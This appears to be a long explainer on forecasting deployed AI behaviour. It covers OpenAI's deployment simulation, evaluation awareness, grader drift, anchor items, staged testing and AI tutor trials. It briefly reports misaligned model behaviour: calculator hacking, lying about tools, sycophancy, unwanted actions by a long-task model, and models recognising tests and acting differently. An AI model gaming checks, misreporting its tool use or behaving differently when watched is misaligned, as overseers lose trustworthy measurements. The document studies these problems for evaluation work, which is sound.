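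Shifts in conversation still matter for errors in the typical category, where the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system during a deployment. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

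### Finding new failures

The third step, the search for unlisted failures, has succeeded once so far. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit found it when they later ran the audit on a simulation of that release. OpenAI could therefore have caught the behaviour before launch. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about.

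An audit of live GPT-5.4 conversations found no unlisted kinds of misaligned behaviour. The researchers conclude that any such kind occurred in at most about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit would detect any kind that appears at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000, and one past success isn't enough to establish that.

### Whether models recognise the simulation

Real conversations contain few of the clues that produce evaluation awareness. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate replies in three settings, then used separate copies of it to look for signs of awareness:

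| Measure | Live use | Simulation | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Model's reasoning considers how others will oversee or judge it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

Exam-style questions or requests for a file called `solution.py` made the conventional evaluations recognisable as tests. When GPT-5.2 misclassified live conversations as tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

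However, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations in this comparison. A candidate normally continues conversations with an older model, and it might detect that the earlier replies differ from its own style. The result also doesn't show which way awareness distorts a forecast. The agents that Hsu and Arnesen studied made worse decisions in tests than in production, so removing the clues could make a model look better.

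### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead uses a second language model to simulate each tool's output.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the model that imitated the tools four aids:

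- a record of what happened in the original session
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool requests and responses
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation ran without the aids and 49.5% of the time when it ran with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

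This is strong evidence that the simulated sessions look real to GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so it may overlook its own mistakes. The record of the original session also becomes less useful when a new model takes a different route through the task. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on the model's own past sessions and found that the rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. Forecasting an unreleased model is harder. The simulation of GPT-5.5 predicted more misalignment in most categories than GPT-5.4 had shown. Comparing those predictions with GPT-5.5's live rates would test the method better.

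### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside auditors can't normally see a company's conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors had used ChatGPT for free in return for letting their conversations be published anonymously. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they used recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

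Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested two more models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and live rates. The forecasts were within about 11-fold of the live rate in 95% of cases, accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones but too imprecise for most release thresholds. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories related to work by agents, such as lying about tools, than in the other categories, and WildChat contains little of that work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

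Auditors also usually lack access to a model's private reasoning, which can reveal whether the model had identified a claim as false. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but this difference could be due to chance.

Anyone can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies by 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary failures may predict serious ones, or that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary failures. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may be biased towards OpenAI's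 models. Using OpenAI's older o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could share that bias.

### What the simulation leaves out

Like a shadow run, a simulation of a single reply can't show how a user would react to it or how a problem might build up over a long conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts, possibly because their graders assess only the latest reply.

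Deployment simulation can't reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The researchers suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This would not help with failures that occur only when people use the model in a new way.

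Old conversations contain few examples of what people will do with a much more capable model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. It also began monitoring whole sessions before restoring limited access.

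The published forecasts also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. For privacy and technical reasons, the researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may ask about more sensitive matters in those conversations. Several graders need to read the model's reasoning, so they would become less reliable if future models reasoned less openly.

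### Simulation beside tests, monitoring and audits

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) divides the company's methods into three groups. Static evaluations measure known risks, adversarial auditing puts a model under pressure to find out how it might fail, and the third group covers behaviour during training and deployment. OpenAI places deployment simulation in the third group, alongside the monitoring of training and internal use, even though a simulation takes place before release.

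In the four-stage scheme, simulation lies between dynamic tasks and deployment monitoring, because it tests a new model on conversations from an older model's live use. In its June account, OpenAI recommends simulation for failures common enough to appear in ordinary traffic, and targeted tests for rare but severe ones. Simulation also requires an earlier deployment, so the electricity supplier could not have used it before its first launch, when it had a mailbox of customers' questions but no conversations with an assistant.

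## Versioned artifacts and comparable results

OpenAI's researchers had kept each dated set of forecasts, so they could measure how two mistakes had affected their GPT-5.4 results. Without records like these, a team can't tell whether a score rose because the system improved or because someone edited the test.

### A record for the billing assistant

A record should list every versioned artifact behind a result. The electricity supplier's record for its February release might look like this, with invented entries:

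| Part | Entry | Change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer's fixed version of 14 January, not "latest" | An unannounced update |
| System prompt | Version 12 | One reworded instruction |
| Tools | Account lookup 3.1; credit tool 2.0, with a $20 limit | A higher limit on credits |
| Test items | Benchmark 2: 640 questions and a checksum | A corrected answer |
| Environment | Copy of the billing system from 3 February; 8 GB of memory; 60 seconds per reply | A shorter time limit |
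| Simulated customer | Model version, prompt 5 and 1,000 scenarios | A politer customer |
| Grader | Amount checker 1.4; rating model's version and prompt 3 | A stricter grader |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; three runs per question | A score from one lucky run |
| Thresholds | 95% on the benchmark, with the whole confidence interval above it | A lower bar |
| Live data | 300 random conversations, 2–15 February | A different mix of customers |

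A *checksum* is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it will almost certainly change if anyone edits the file. *Temperature* controls how random the model's word choices are.

### Which tests to repeat after a change

*READY or Not* uses such a record to decide how much testing to repeat. Its framework, READY, qualifies an agent together with the people who check its work. In the case study, 16 AI systems answered questions about 750 medical cases, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and a rule sent the less confident answers to a clinician. The researchers chose the rule using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

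GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, however, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Both review figures assume that clinicians get 90% of the reviewed cases right, an accuracy rate the researchers did not measure.

READY stores assumptions like this 90% separately from the *evaluation lineage*, which identifies the versions of everything that produced the evidence, down to the random seeds. The separation determines how much a team has to redo:

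| What changes | What the team does | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| The target, costs or assumed quality of human review | Recalculates from saved results | Clerks turn out to make more mistakes |
| The grader or the definition of success | Re-scores saved runs, if they contain everything the new grader needs | Answers must now mention cheaper tariffs |
| The agent, tools, environment or kinds of cases | Runs the agent again | The assistant gets a new model |

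Suppose the billing assistant answers 70% of questions alone and gets 92% of those right. It sends the rest to clerks, who the supplier assumes are right 95% of the time. Overall reliability is then 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 95% = 92.9%. If a check shows that the clerks are right only 85% of the time, reliability falls to 89.9%, which the supplier can calculate without running the assistant again. But if the supplier then changes which questions go to clerks, it needs a new held-out evaluation, because under READY a team may not adjust its rule after seeing the held-out results.

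Re-scoring old conversations with a new grader requires logs that record what the grader checks. If it checks whether the assistant looked up both of a customer's meters, but the logs contain only the final replies, the team has to run those conversations again.

READY also requires a new record for every correction. Suppose a version scores 96% on 600 questions, and clerks later find that nine answers counted as correct were wrong, which lowers the score to 94.5%. Overwriting the old record would make it look as if the team had ignored its 95% gate, even though the version met the gate with the score known at the time.

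### What a BenchmarkCard adds

A version number doesn't explain what a test assumes about real use. The *BenchmarkCard* proposed by Raman and colleagues documents those assumptions. The benchmark's author fills in the facts about the test once, and each deployer then judges whether they hold for its own use. These rows come from their card for the Oxford medical trial:

| Question | Author's answer, given once | Deployer's answer, for patients using a chatbot |
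|---|---|---|
| Who created the examples? | Seven physicians: three wrote them and four reviewed them | Does not hold: patients write their own queries |
| One message or several? | One | Does not hold: conversations have several turns |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Yes | Does not hold: the user decides |

A company building a tool for doctors could reuse the author's answers but might decide that the first assumption holds, because doctors would write the queries. By comparing several cards, it could pick the benchmark closest to its own use or find that none is close. But the cards don't show how much each mismatch matters. In Raman and colleagues' breakdown of the gap, multi-turn conversations lowered scores more than patient-written queries did, but the card marks both "does not hold". The researchers have not tested whether the cards improve deployment decisions.

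### When the model and the test both change

Suppose an old model scored 78 on an old test, and a new model scores 72 on a new one. The new model looks 6 points worse. The team then runs the old model on the new test and gets 70:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 78 | 70 |
| New model | Not run | 72 |

The old model scored 8 points lower when only the test changed, and the new model scored 2 points higher than the old one on the new test. The change of test therefore accounts for −8 and the change of model for +2, which add up to the observed −6. Running the new model on the old test would fill in the last cell and show whether the improvement depends on the test. If it scored 82 there, its advantage over the old model would be 4 points instead of 2.

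If the old model is no longer available, the team can use *anchor items*, which are questions that appear in both tests. Suppose each test has 600 questions and they share 200. In the team's saved results, the old model got 164 of the 200 right. The new model gets 168, a gain of 2 percentage points. Subtracting that gain from the new model's score of 72 on the new test gives an estimated 70 for the old model, the same as the rerun.

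The anchor estimate is less certain, though. If the new model correctly answered 14 anchor questions that the old one missed, and missed 10 that the old one got right, the true gain could be anywhere from about −3 to +7 points. The estimate also assumes that the gain on the anchors holds for the other 400 questions. Anchors are the oldest questions in the new test, so they are the most likely to have leaked into the new model's training data. Questions that the team has used to fix its system make especially poor anchors.

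Percentage points are also a crude unit near the top of the scale, where there is little room to improve. Exam designers instead estimate each question's difficulty and use the shared anchor questions to put both tests on one scale. According to *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), the anchors need to remain stable only as a group. Its method also includes the uncertainty from linking the tests in the final comparison.

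Models can also provide the link. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the same models answer every question, which connects the different parts of the benchmark. A team that has lost its old model could use other models as the link if it has their saved results and can still run those models on the new test. But *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that if a new model is much stronger or weaker than the models used to set the scale, there may be too few anchors near its level.

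METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that revising a test can raise some models' results and lower others'. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to different evaluation software. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, so no single conversion factor fits both.

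Some of these changes are noise, and the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both sets of software and found that the software explained a relatively small share of the change. Progress nevertheless looked faster by the new estimates, with time horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days by the old estimates.

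Rescaling scores can help when a test contains known errors. The research group Epoch AI rescales scores on the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark in which 43% of the problems in the first three tiers had errors. It treats 57% as the maximum, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. This assumes that models get no credit for the faulty problems. If a model also has a score on the corrected version, Epoch uses only that score.

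### Small changes in settings and graders

Scores can move by several points even when the model and test stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they counted. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. If two models each had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their single-run scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 2-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

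Computing resources also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the most and least generous setups for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working at a command line, produced scores 6 points apart. Terminal-Bench's developers have since used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the new version removed eight of the previous 74 tasks and revised 20. The other 46 could serve as anchors only if the new limits don't affect them.

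Different software can also run the same test differently. The Decoder reports that four popular benchmark libraries compared by Epoch AI used different prompts and temperatures for the same science questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* adds that a model's score can depend on which company provides access to it.

A new grader can cause larger shifts. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Changing a model's version shifted average scores by up to 133 points, which a school could mistake for a sharp decline in its students' writing. Recalibrating the graders against essays with human scores removed nearly all of that shift, but the graders still disagreed about individual essays.

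Recalibration works only for some kinds of change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three model graders score the same machine-learning research proposals, and they distinguish three outcomes:

- If every score shifts by a similar amount, the team can recalibrate.
- If the proposals change order, the team has to score the old ones again with the new grader.
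- If the new grader gives almost everything the same score, the team should not use it for that task.

The new version of Mistral's grader gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. With the new version, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new grader with about 200 calls on a fixed set of anchors before relying on it. They also found no general rule that newer graders are stricter. Newer graders are not reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found only one robust gain between neighbouring versions, from the smallest Qwen3 grader to the next size up.

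A team can also use anchors to find out whether a falling live score comes from the system or the grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a method in which the current grader keeps re-scoring a fixed set of old replies that have human labels. The system can't change those replies, so if their scores move, the grader has changed. The method detected an unannounced change of grader in all 60 runs of one experiment. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary statistical test after every new result, raised alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. If the live scores and the anchors trigger alarms at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the change to the grader. The team should then check the system separately, because both may have changed.

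### What a team cannot freeze

Recording the name of a hosted model does not preserve access to it. Sunkavalli lost one of the 12 graders partway through the study, when its provider restricted access to that version. A team can prepare for this by running the old model on the new test while it is still available, as METR did for two models.

Saved copies of live websites make tests more repeatable, but an agent may follow a link to a page that nobody saved. Tests with people are also hard to repeat, because the 150 customers who tried the billing assistant can't become first-time users again. The supplier can instead assign new recruits at random to the old and new versions of the assistant.

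*Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system at Cisco that saves transcripts, reference answers, summaries and grades in separate files. This let the team test newer models later with the same graders and measures. Keeping data private, however, limits what outsiders can check. The public files contain the raw material for 92 public meetings but only aggregate results for 22 private ones, so outsiders can check the averages for the private meetings but can't re-grade the summaries.

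The team itself faces the same limit when it deletes data. If the electricity supplier must delete conversations after 90 days, it can keep the scores but can't run a new grader on the conversations. It could replace them with invented conversations that have the same faults, but these wouldn't be a random sample of real use.

### Releasing results for each question

Outsiders can't use anchors if a developer publishes only a total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should normally publish the questions, test conditions, responses and individual scores. Its archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

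Results for each question can expose faults that an average hides. One set of questions in the archive tests simple deductions, such as working out what Emily the wolf fears if wolves fear mice. The researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right, and the groups largely matched the animal in the correct answer. Some models probably favoured certain animals, so their scores did not measure deduction alone.

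These results also help people update a test. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) chose questions that were moderately difficult for the models available in August 2026. The questions stayed in that range for only about six weeks, but the developers published each question's difficulty, so others can make a new selection without writing a new test.

Releasing one set of results takes fairly little work because the evaluator already has the responses. Someone still has to convert and check the files, and a shared archive needs ongoing maintenance. Privacy is a harder problem for tests based on real conversations. The supplier could publish whether each answer was right, with a question number but no text. Outsiders could then repeat the anchor calculation but not check the official answers for mistakes.

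The strongest objection to publishing test questions is that they can leak into training data. The item-level proposal's response is that a public list would help developers remove them. But this works only if developers use the list, and leading models memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified even though it was public. Publishing questions also conflicts with the Ladder, which protects a test by revealing very little about each result. The proposal allows for hidden questions, access for verified researchers and delayed release. A team could therefore publish questions as it retires them and keep its anchor questions secret until it has used them to link the next version.

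## The argument that staging narrows the gap

Good records let a team trace a score to its cause, but they don't show that running the stages was worthwhile. The argument that staging narrows the gap has six premises:

1. The gap comes from differences between test and use that a team can identify.
2. Each later stage removes differences that the earlier ones leave.
3. The stages do not share all their blind spots.
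4. Feedback improves the early stages without merely fitting them to past cases.
5. What held for the last release largely holds for the next.
6. Someone acts on the results.

The forecast sense of the claim, that staging makes predictions of live performance more accurate, needs premises 1 to 5. A new stage improves a forecast only if it includes some aspect of real use that earlier tests left out, so the team has to know what is missing (premise 1) and build a stage that adds it (premise 2). The stages must not all miss the same faults (premise 3), or a run of good results will make the team overconfident. The team also uses lessons from old failures and old versions to predict how a new version will perform, so those lessons have to carry over (premises 4 and 5).

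In the performance sense, the claim is that users get a better system. This claim also depends on premise 6, because a team can correctly predict that a system will perform poorly and release it anyway.

A team can sometimes forecast well without extra stages by subtracting the usual gap from the next benchmark score. This method relies only on premise 5. Advocates of staging need the other premises to show that the extra tests make the forecast more accurate.

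### Premises 1 and 2: removing differences between test and use

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of a model can't identify how a product built on it will behave. The paper writes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as the prompt and tools, and C is the setting, including the users. In the paper's example, two medical services use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about medical history, current medications and allergies first. Testing the model alone could not have revealed the resulting difference in the services' behaviour.

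This is a good argument against testing only the model. But the electricity supplier tests its finished assistant, and the later stages of testing include more of the real setting.

A harder problem for premise 1 is that people tend to identify the important differences only after something has gone wrong. Mondal and Bhardwaj trace their 28 failures to three causes: tests that measure the wrong thing, tests that end too soon to detect lasting effects, and averages that hide harm to particular groups. A team can use this list to design its stages, but the list comes from failures that someone had already explained, so it can't show how much of the next gap a team would identify in advance. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that identifiable differences explain enough of the gap to be worth removing. In the Oxford medical trial, differences visible in the conversations seemed to account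 for about half of the drop.

For premise 2, Zeng and colleagues' work on graphics-chip programs gives clear examples of a later stage revealing problems that an earlier one can't. In an isolated test, a faulty program could read past the end of its data without crashing because the neighbouring memory happened to be readable. Inside the full model, the same fault could cause a crash. Other programs sped up the model's processing of a prompt but didn't help it generate a reply. All ten models that Zeng and colleagues tuned ran faster than untuned models, but this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the extra stage from that of the tuning.

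A later stage can also introduce a new misleading difference. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 75 of 153 students were randomly given early access to AI help while learning to write proofs. Those students scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm exam without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.60 to +0.66, so there was no sign that the better homework reflected more learning. Homework is closer to real study than a benchmark of the AI's explanations, but students could use the AI to do it. Making each stage more realistic is therefore not enough to establish Premise 2. The team has to work out which misleading differences each stage adds as well as which it removes, and a tutoring company would need at least one measure of what students can do unaided.

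### Premise 3: three gates and a shared blind spot

Suppose 20% of candidate releases are bad, and each of three gates misses 40% of the bad ones and rejects 5% of the good ones. If the gates miss bad releases independently, 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the bad releases pass all three.

Now suppose that 30% of bad releases have faults that no gate can detect. Each gate still misses 40% of bad releases overall, so it must miss one in seven of the detectable ones (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4). The share that passes all three gates is then:

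0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³ ≈ 30.2%

For 1,000 candidates, the results after each gate are:

| Gates passed | Good releases left | Bad releases left, independent misses | Share bad | Bad releases left, shared blind spot | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% | 200 | 20% |
| One | 760 | 80 | 9.5% | 80 | 9.5% |
| Two | 722 | 32 | 4.2% | 63 | 8.0% |
| Three | 686 | 13 | 1.8% | 60 | 8.1% |

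Of the releases that pass all three gates, 1.8% are bad if the gates' misses are independent and 8.1% are bad with the shared blind spot. A team that wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate its share of bad releases by a factor of more than four. With the shared blind spot, the third gate stops only two or three bad releases but rejects 36 good ones, so the share of bad releases is slightly higher after three gates than after two.

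Measuring each gate separately wouldn't reveal the shared blind spot, because each gate misses 40% of bad versions whether or not the misses are independent. To detect it, the team has to run several gates on the same known-bad versions, including those that the first gate rejects. The first two gates would both pass about 16 of 100 bad versions if their misses were independent, but about 31 with the shared blind spot. The known-bad versions should come from live failures or outside reviewers, because a team can't plant a fault it hasn't thought of.

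Real tests do share blind spots. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether a model helps users check its answers, for example by citing evidence or admitting uncertainty. Only τ-bench gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches an answer. The supplier could run all 16 and still not know whether customers could verify a bill. Simulated customers may not help either. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose using them, but consider the sharpest objection to be that a language model playing the user may have the same blind spots as the system under test. They would therefore calibrate simulators against live data and never let a simulator approve a release on its own.

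Stages that use different kinds of evidence probably share fewer blind spots than similar benchmarks do. They can still share a source of error, as when OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train its sycophantic GPT-4o update and to test it. Whether the second and third gates are worth adding depends largely on how much the blind spots overlap. In the example, the first gate alone cuts the share of bad releases from 20% to 9.5%. With the shared blind spot, the other two gates cut it by less than 2 more percentage points.

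### Premise 4: learning from past failures

A team that keeps revising its tests and its system together can overfit one to the other. Even a real fix may work only in the conditions that prompted it. Zeng and colleagues tune their programs to the workloads they observe and acknowledge that a service with very different prompts or reply lengths would need new measurements and checks.

Past failures are a good guide if the same causes keep recurring. Suppose clerks find 50 failures in a random sample of March's conversations. Twenty involve customers with two meters, 15 involve the energy rebate, 8 involve a change of tariff, and the other 7 each have a different cause. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind from the share of kinds seen only once:

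7 / 50 = 14%

Tests that cover all ten causes should therefore cover about 86% of April's failures, as long as the customers and the assistant stay much the same. If 30 of the 50 failures had causes that no other failure shared, the tests would cover only about 40%.

A team can use this calculation to estimate whether its old failures are worth turning into tests, which partly answers the objection. The calculation also implies diminishing returns. If the supplier completely fixes all ten causes, failures should fall by about 86%, but every remaining failure will have a cause that the tests don't cover.

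### Premise 5: three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors show how much results can differ between settings. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) tested Gemini in mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone, where students used it in pairs under a teacher's direction. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice website, in Tennessee middle schools. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant based on GPT-4o at the University of Maryland.

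| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 schools | Students needing extra help in 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| How they met the tutor | In half of their maths lessons | In daily remedial sessions, where they chose whether to ask it for help | As an option on the course website |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% used it at least once |
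| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Stronger students gained more: the effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation of earlier skill, so a student one standard deviation below average would have gained about 0.06. The Tennessee gains were about what would be expected from other studies of Khan Academy without AI. The control classes did not use Khan Academy, so the trial can't separate the tutor's effect from that of ordinary practice on the site.

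A developer who used the Sierra Leone result to forecast the Maryland one would have got even the direction wrong. But the two studies differed in almost everything, including the tutor, and the university setting does not seem to explain the loss. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, when instructors designed the AI tools themselves. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a gain of 0.23 among 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward. How instructors and students use a tutor may matter more than where they use it, but these studies can't isolate that effect.

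The Maryland result is also doubtful. The −0.37 estimate comes from sections of the same course. Across all courses the estimate was −0.29, which was not significant at the 5% level. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), Bartanen argues that such large losses are implausible when so few students used the tool. If the whole loss had come through the 15% who did, they would have lost an average of 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to about the 3rd percentile. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers instead of supplying them. The university reports that the losses held even for students who had access to the assistant and never used it, so any real effect must have come partly from something other than students' own use of it.

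The tutor trials are a harsh test of premise 5, which concerns successive releases of one product to similar users. The evidence for that case is more encouraging. When OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, repeating the previous model's rates worked about as well overall as the company's simulation, though some rates changed sharply. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial so that classes could use the latest version, as they normally would. The result is therefore an average over both models and can't show whether the gain was the same after the update.

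Changing the model can also stop an old fix from working. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same instructions for helping users check answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for this help rose from 0.42 to 2.00 for Claude Opus 4.7 but stayed at 0.33 for GPT-4o. Premise 5 is therefore less safe after the model changes than after a reply is slightly reworded.

### Premise 6: acting on the results

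Most of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had struggled to turn results into changes. Managers can also overrule a clear result. In the three-gate example with independent misses, suppose they approve a quarter of the bad releases that the gates rejected. The share of bad releases reaching customers is then:

6.4% + 0.25 × 93.6% = 29.8%

That is almost as high as with the shared blind spot. The team could still make accurate forecasts, because it would know which releases the gates had rejected.

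The tutoring projects did lead to action. Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy made its tutor open by default in January 2026 and later redesigned it to take part throughout practice, because students weren't seeking its help. The University of Maryland kept its assistant after the negative trial, and its *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* tells instructors to use the tool as a structured supplement to course materials and office hours. Both responses are reasonable, but each amounts to a new version of the service, and the old version's results can't show whether the new one helps students more. Gates and override rules fixed in advance make it harder to ignore a bad result, but the team still has to test its remedy.

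### Alternatives to a full pipeline

A full pipeline is easiest to justify when failures are serious and releases are frequent, because the team can reuse its tests many times. In other settings, one of three simpler approaches may do better:

| Approach | Where it beats a full pipeline | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Build better benchmarks | Many buyers need to compare models on a task with checkable answers and little user involvement, such as copying figures from invoices | Cost, since one good test serves everyone |
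| Run a randomised trial early | The benefit or harm appears slowly, a single failure does little damage, and the product won't change much during the trial | Risk, since a slow harm reaches few people before anyone measures it |
| Release to a few users and monitor closely | Failures are cheap, quick to spot and easy to reverse, as with suggested subject lines for emails | Speed |

Advocates of better benchmarks can point to *StudentBench* (2026), which measures learning directly. It randomly assigns students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and compares how much they improve on material from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. New AI tutors are added as they become available, and none has access to the final test. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. Measuring learning directly largely answers Mondal and Bhardwaj's objection that harder questions can't fix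 a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. But the study assigned its students to tutoring sessions, whereas many students in Tennessee rarely asked their tutor for help. A benchmark built from real conversations can have the same limitation. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that WildBench draws on more than a million logged chats but scores only single responses.

An early randomised trial depends on fewer assumptions than a pipeline. It measures the outcome among real users, so for the version tested, nobody has to identify every difference between test and use or worry about overlapping gates. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Maryland's provost requested the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students, so the university learned of a possible harm before most students were exposed to it. Running a trial this early would be much less acceptable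 for a medical chatbot that might miss a bleed around the brain, because the participants would be the first to encounter its serious faults.

Trials can also be less informative than their size suggests. Maryland randomised 30 instructors, with about 79 students each, and students of the same instructor tend to get similar grades. If differences between instructors account for a tenth of the variation in grades (an invented figure), the effective number of independently randomised students is:

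2,379 / (1 + 78 × 0.1) ≈ 270

Faster trials have their own weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes short, practitioner-led trials of an AI science tutor for GCSEs, the English school exams usually taken at 16. The tutor group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group, but 30.7% of the 929 students who took the first test missed the last one. A larger share of students missed it in the control group (33.2%) than in the tutor group (27.7%). If the control group lost more of its strongest students, the trial overstated the gain.

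Limited release is a suitable way to find some of the billing assistant's faults. Releasing the assistant to 2% of customers would produce about 1,000 conversations a month. At a live rate of 0.28%, about three of those would result in an improper credit, and with a $20 limit they would cost the supplier at most about $60. One run with the simulated customers costs $900, so for this fault alone, watching real accounts would be cheaper. Limited release is less suitable for rarer and more serious faults. If the assistant gave dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no case in the first month, and the first case would involve a real customer.

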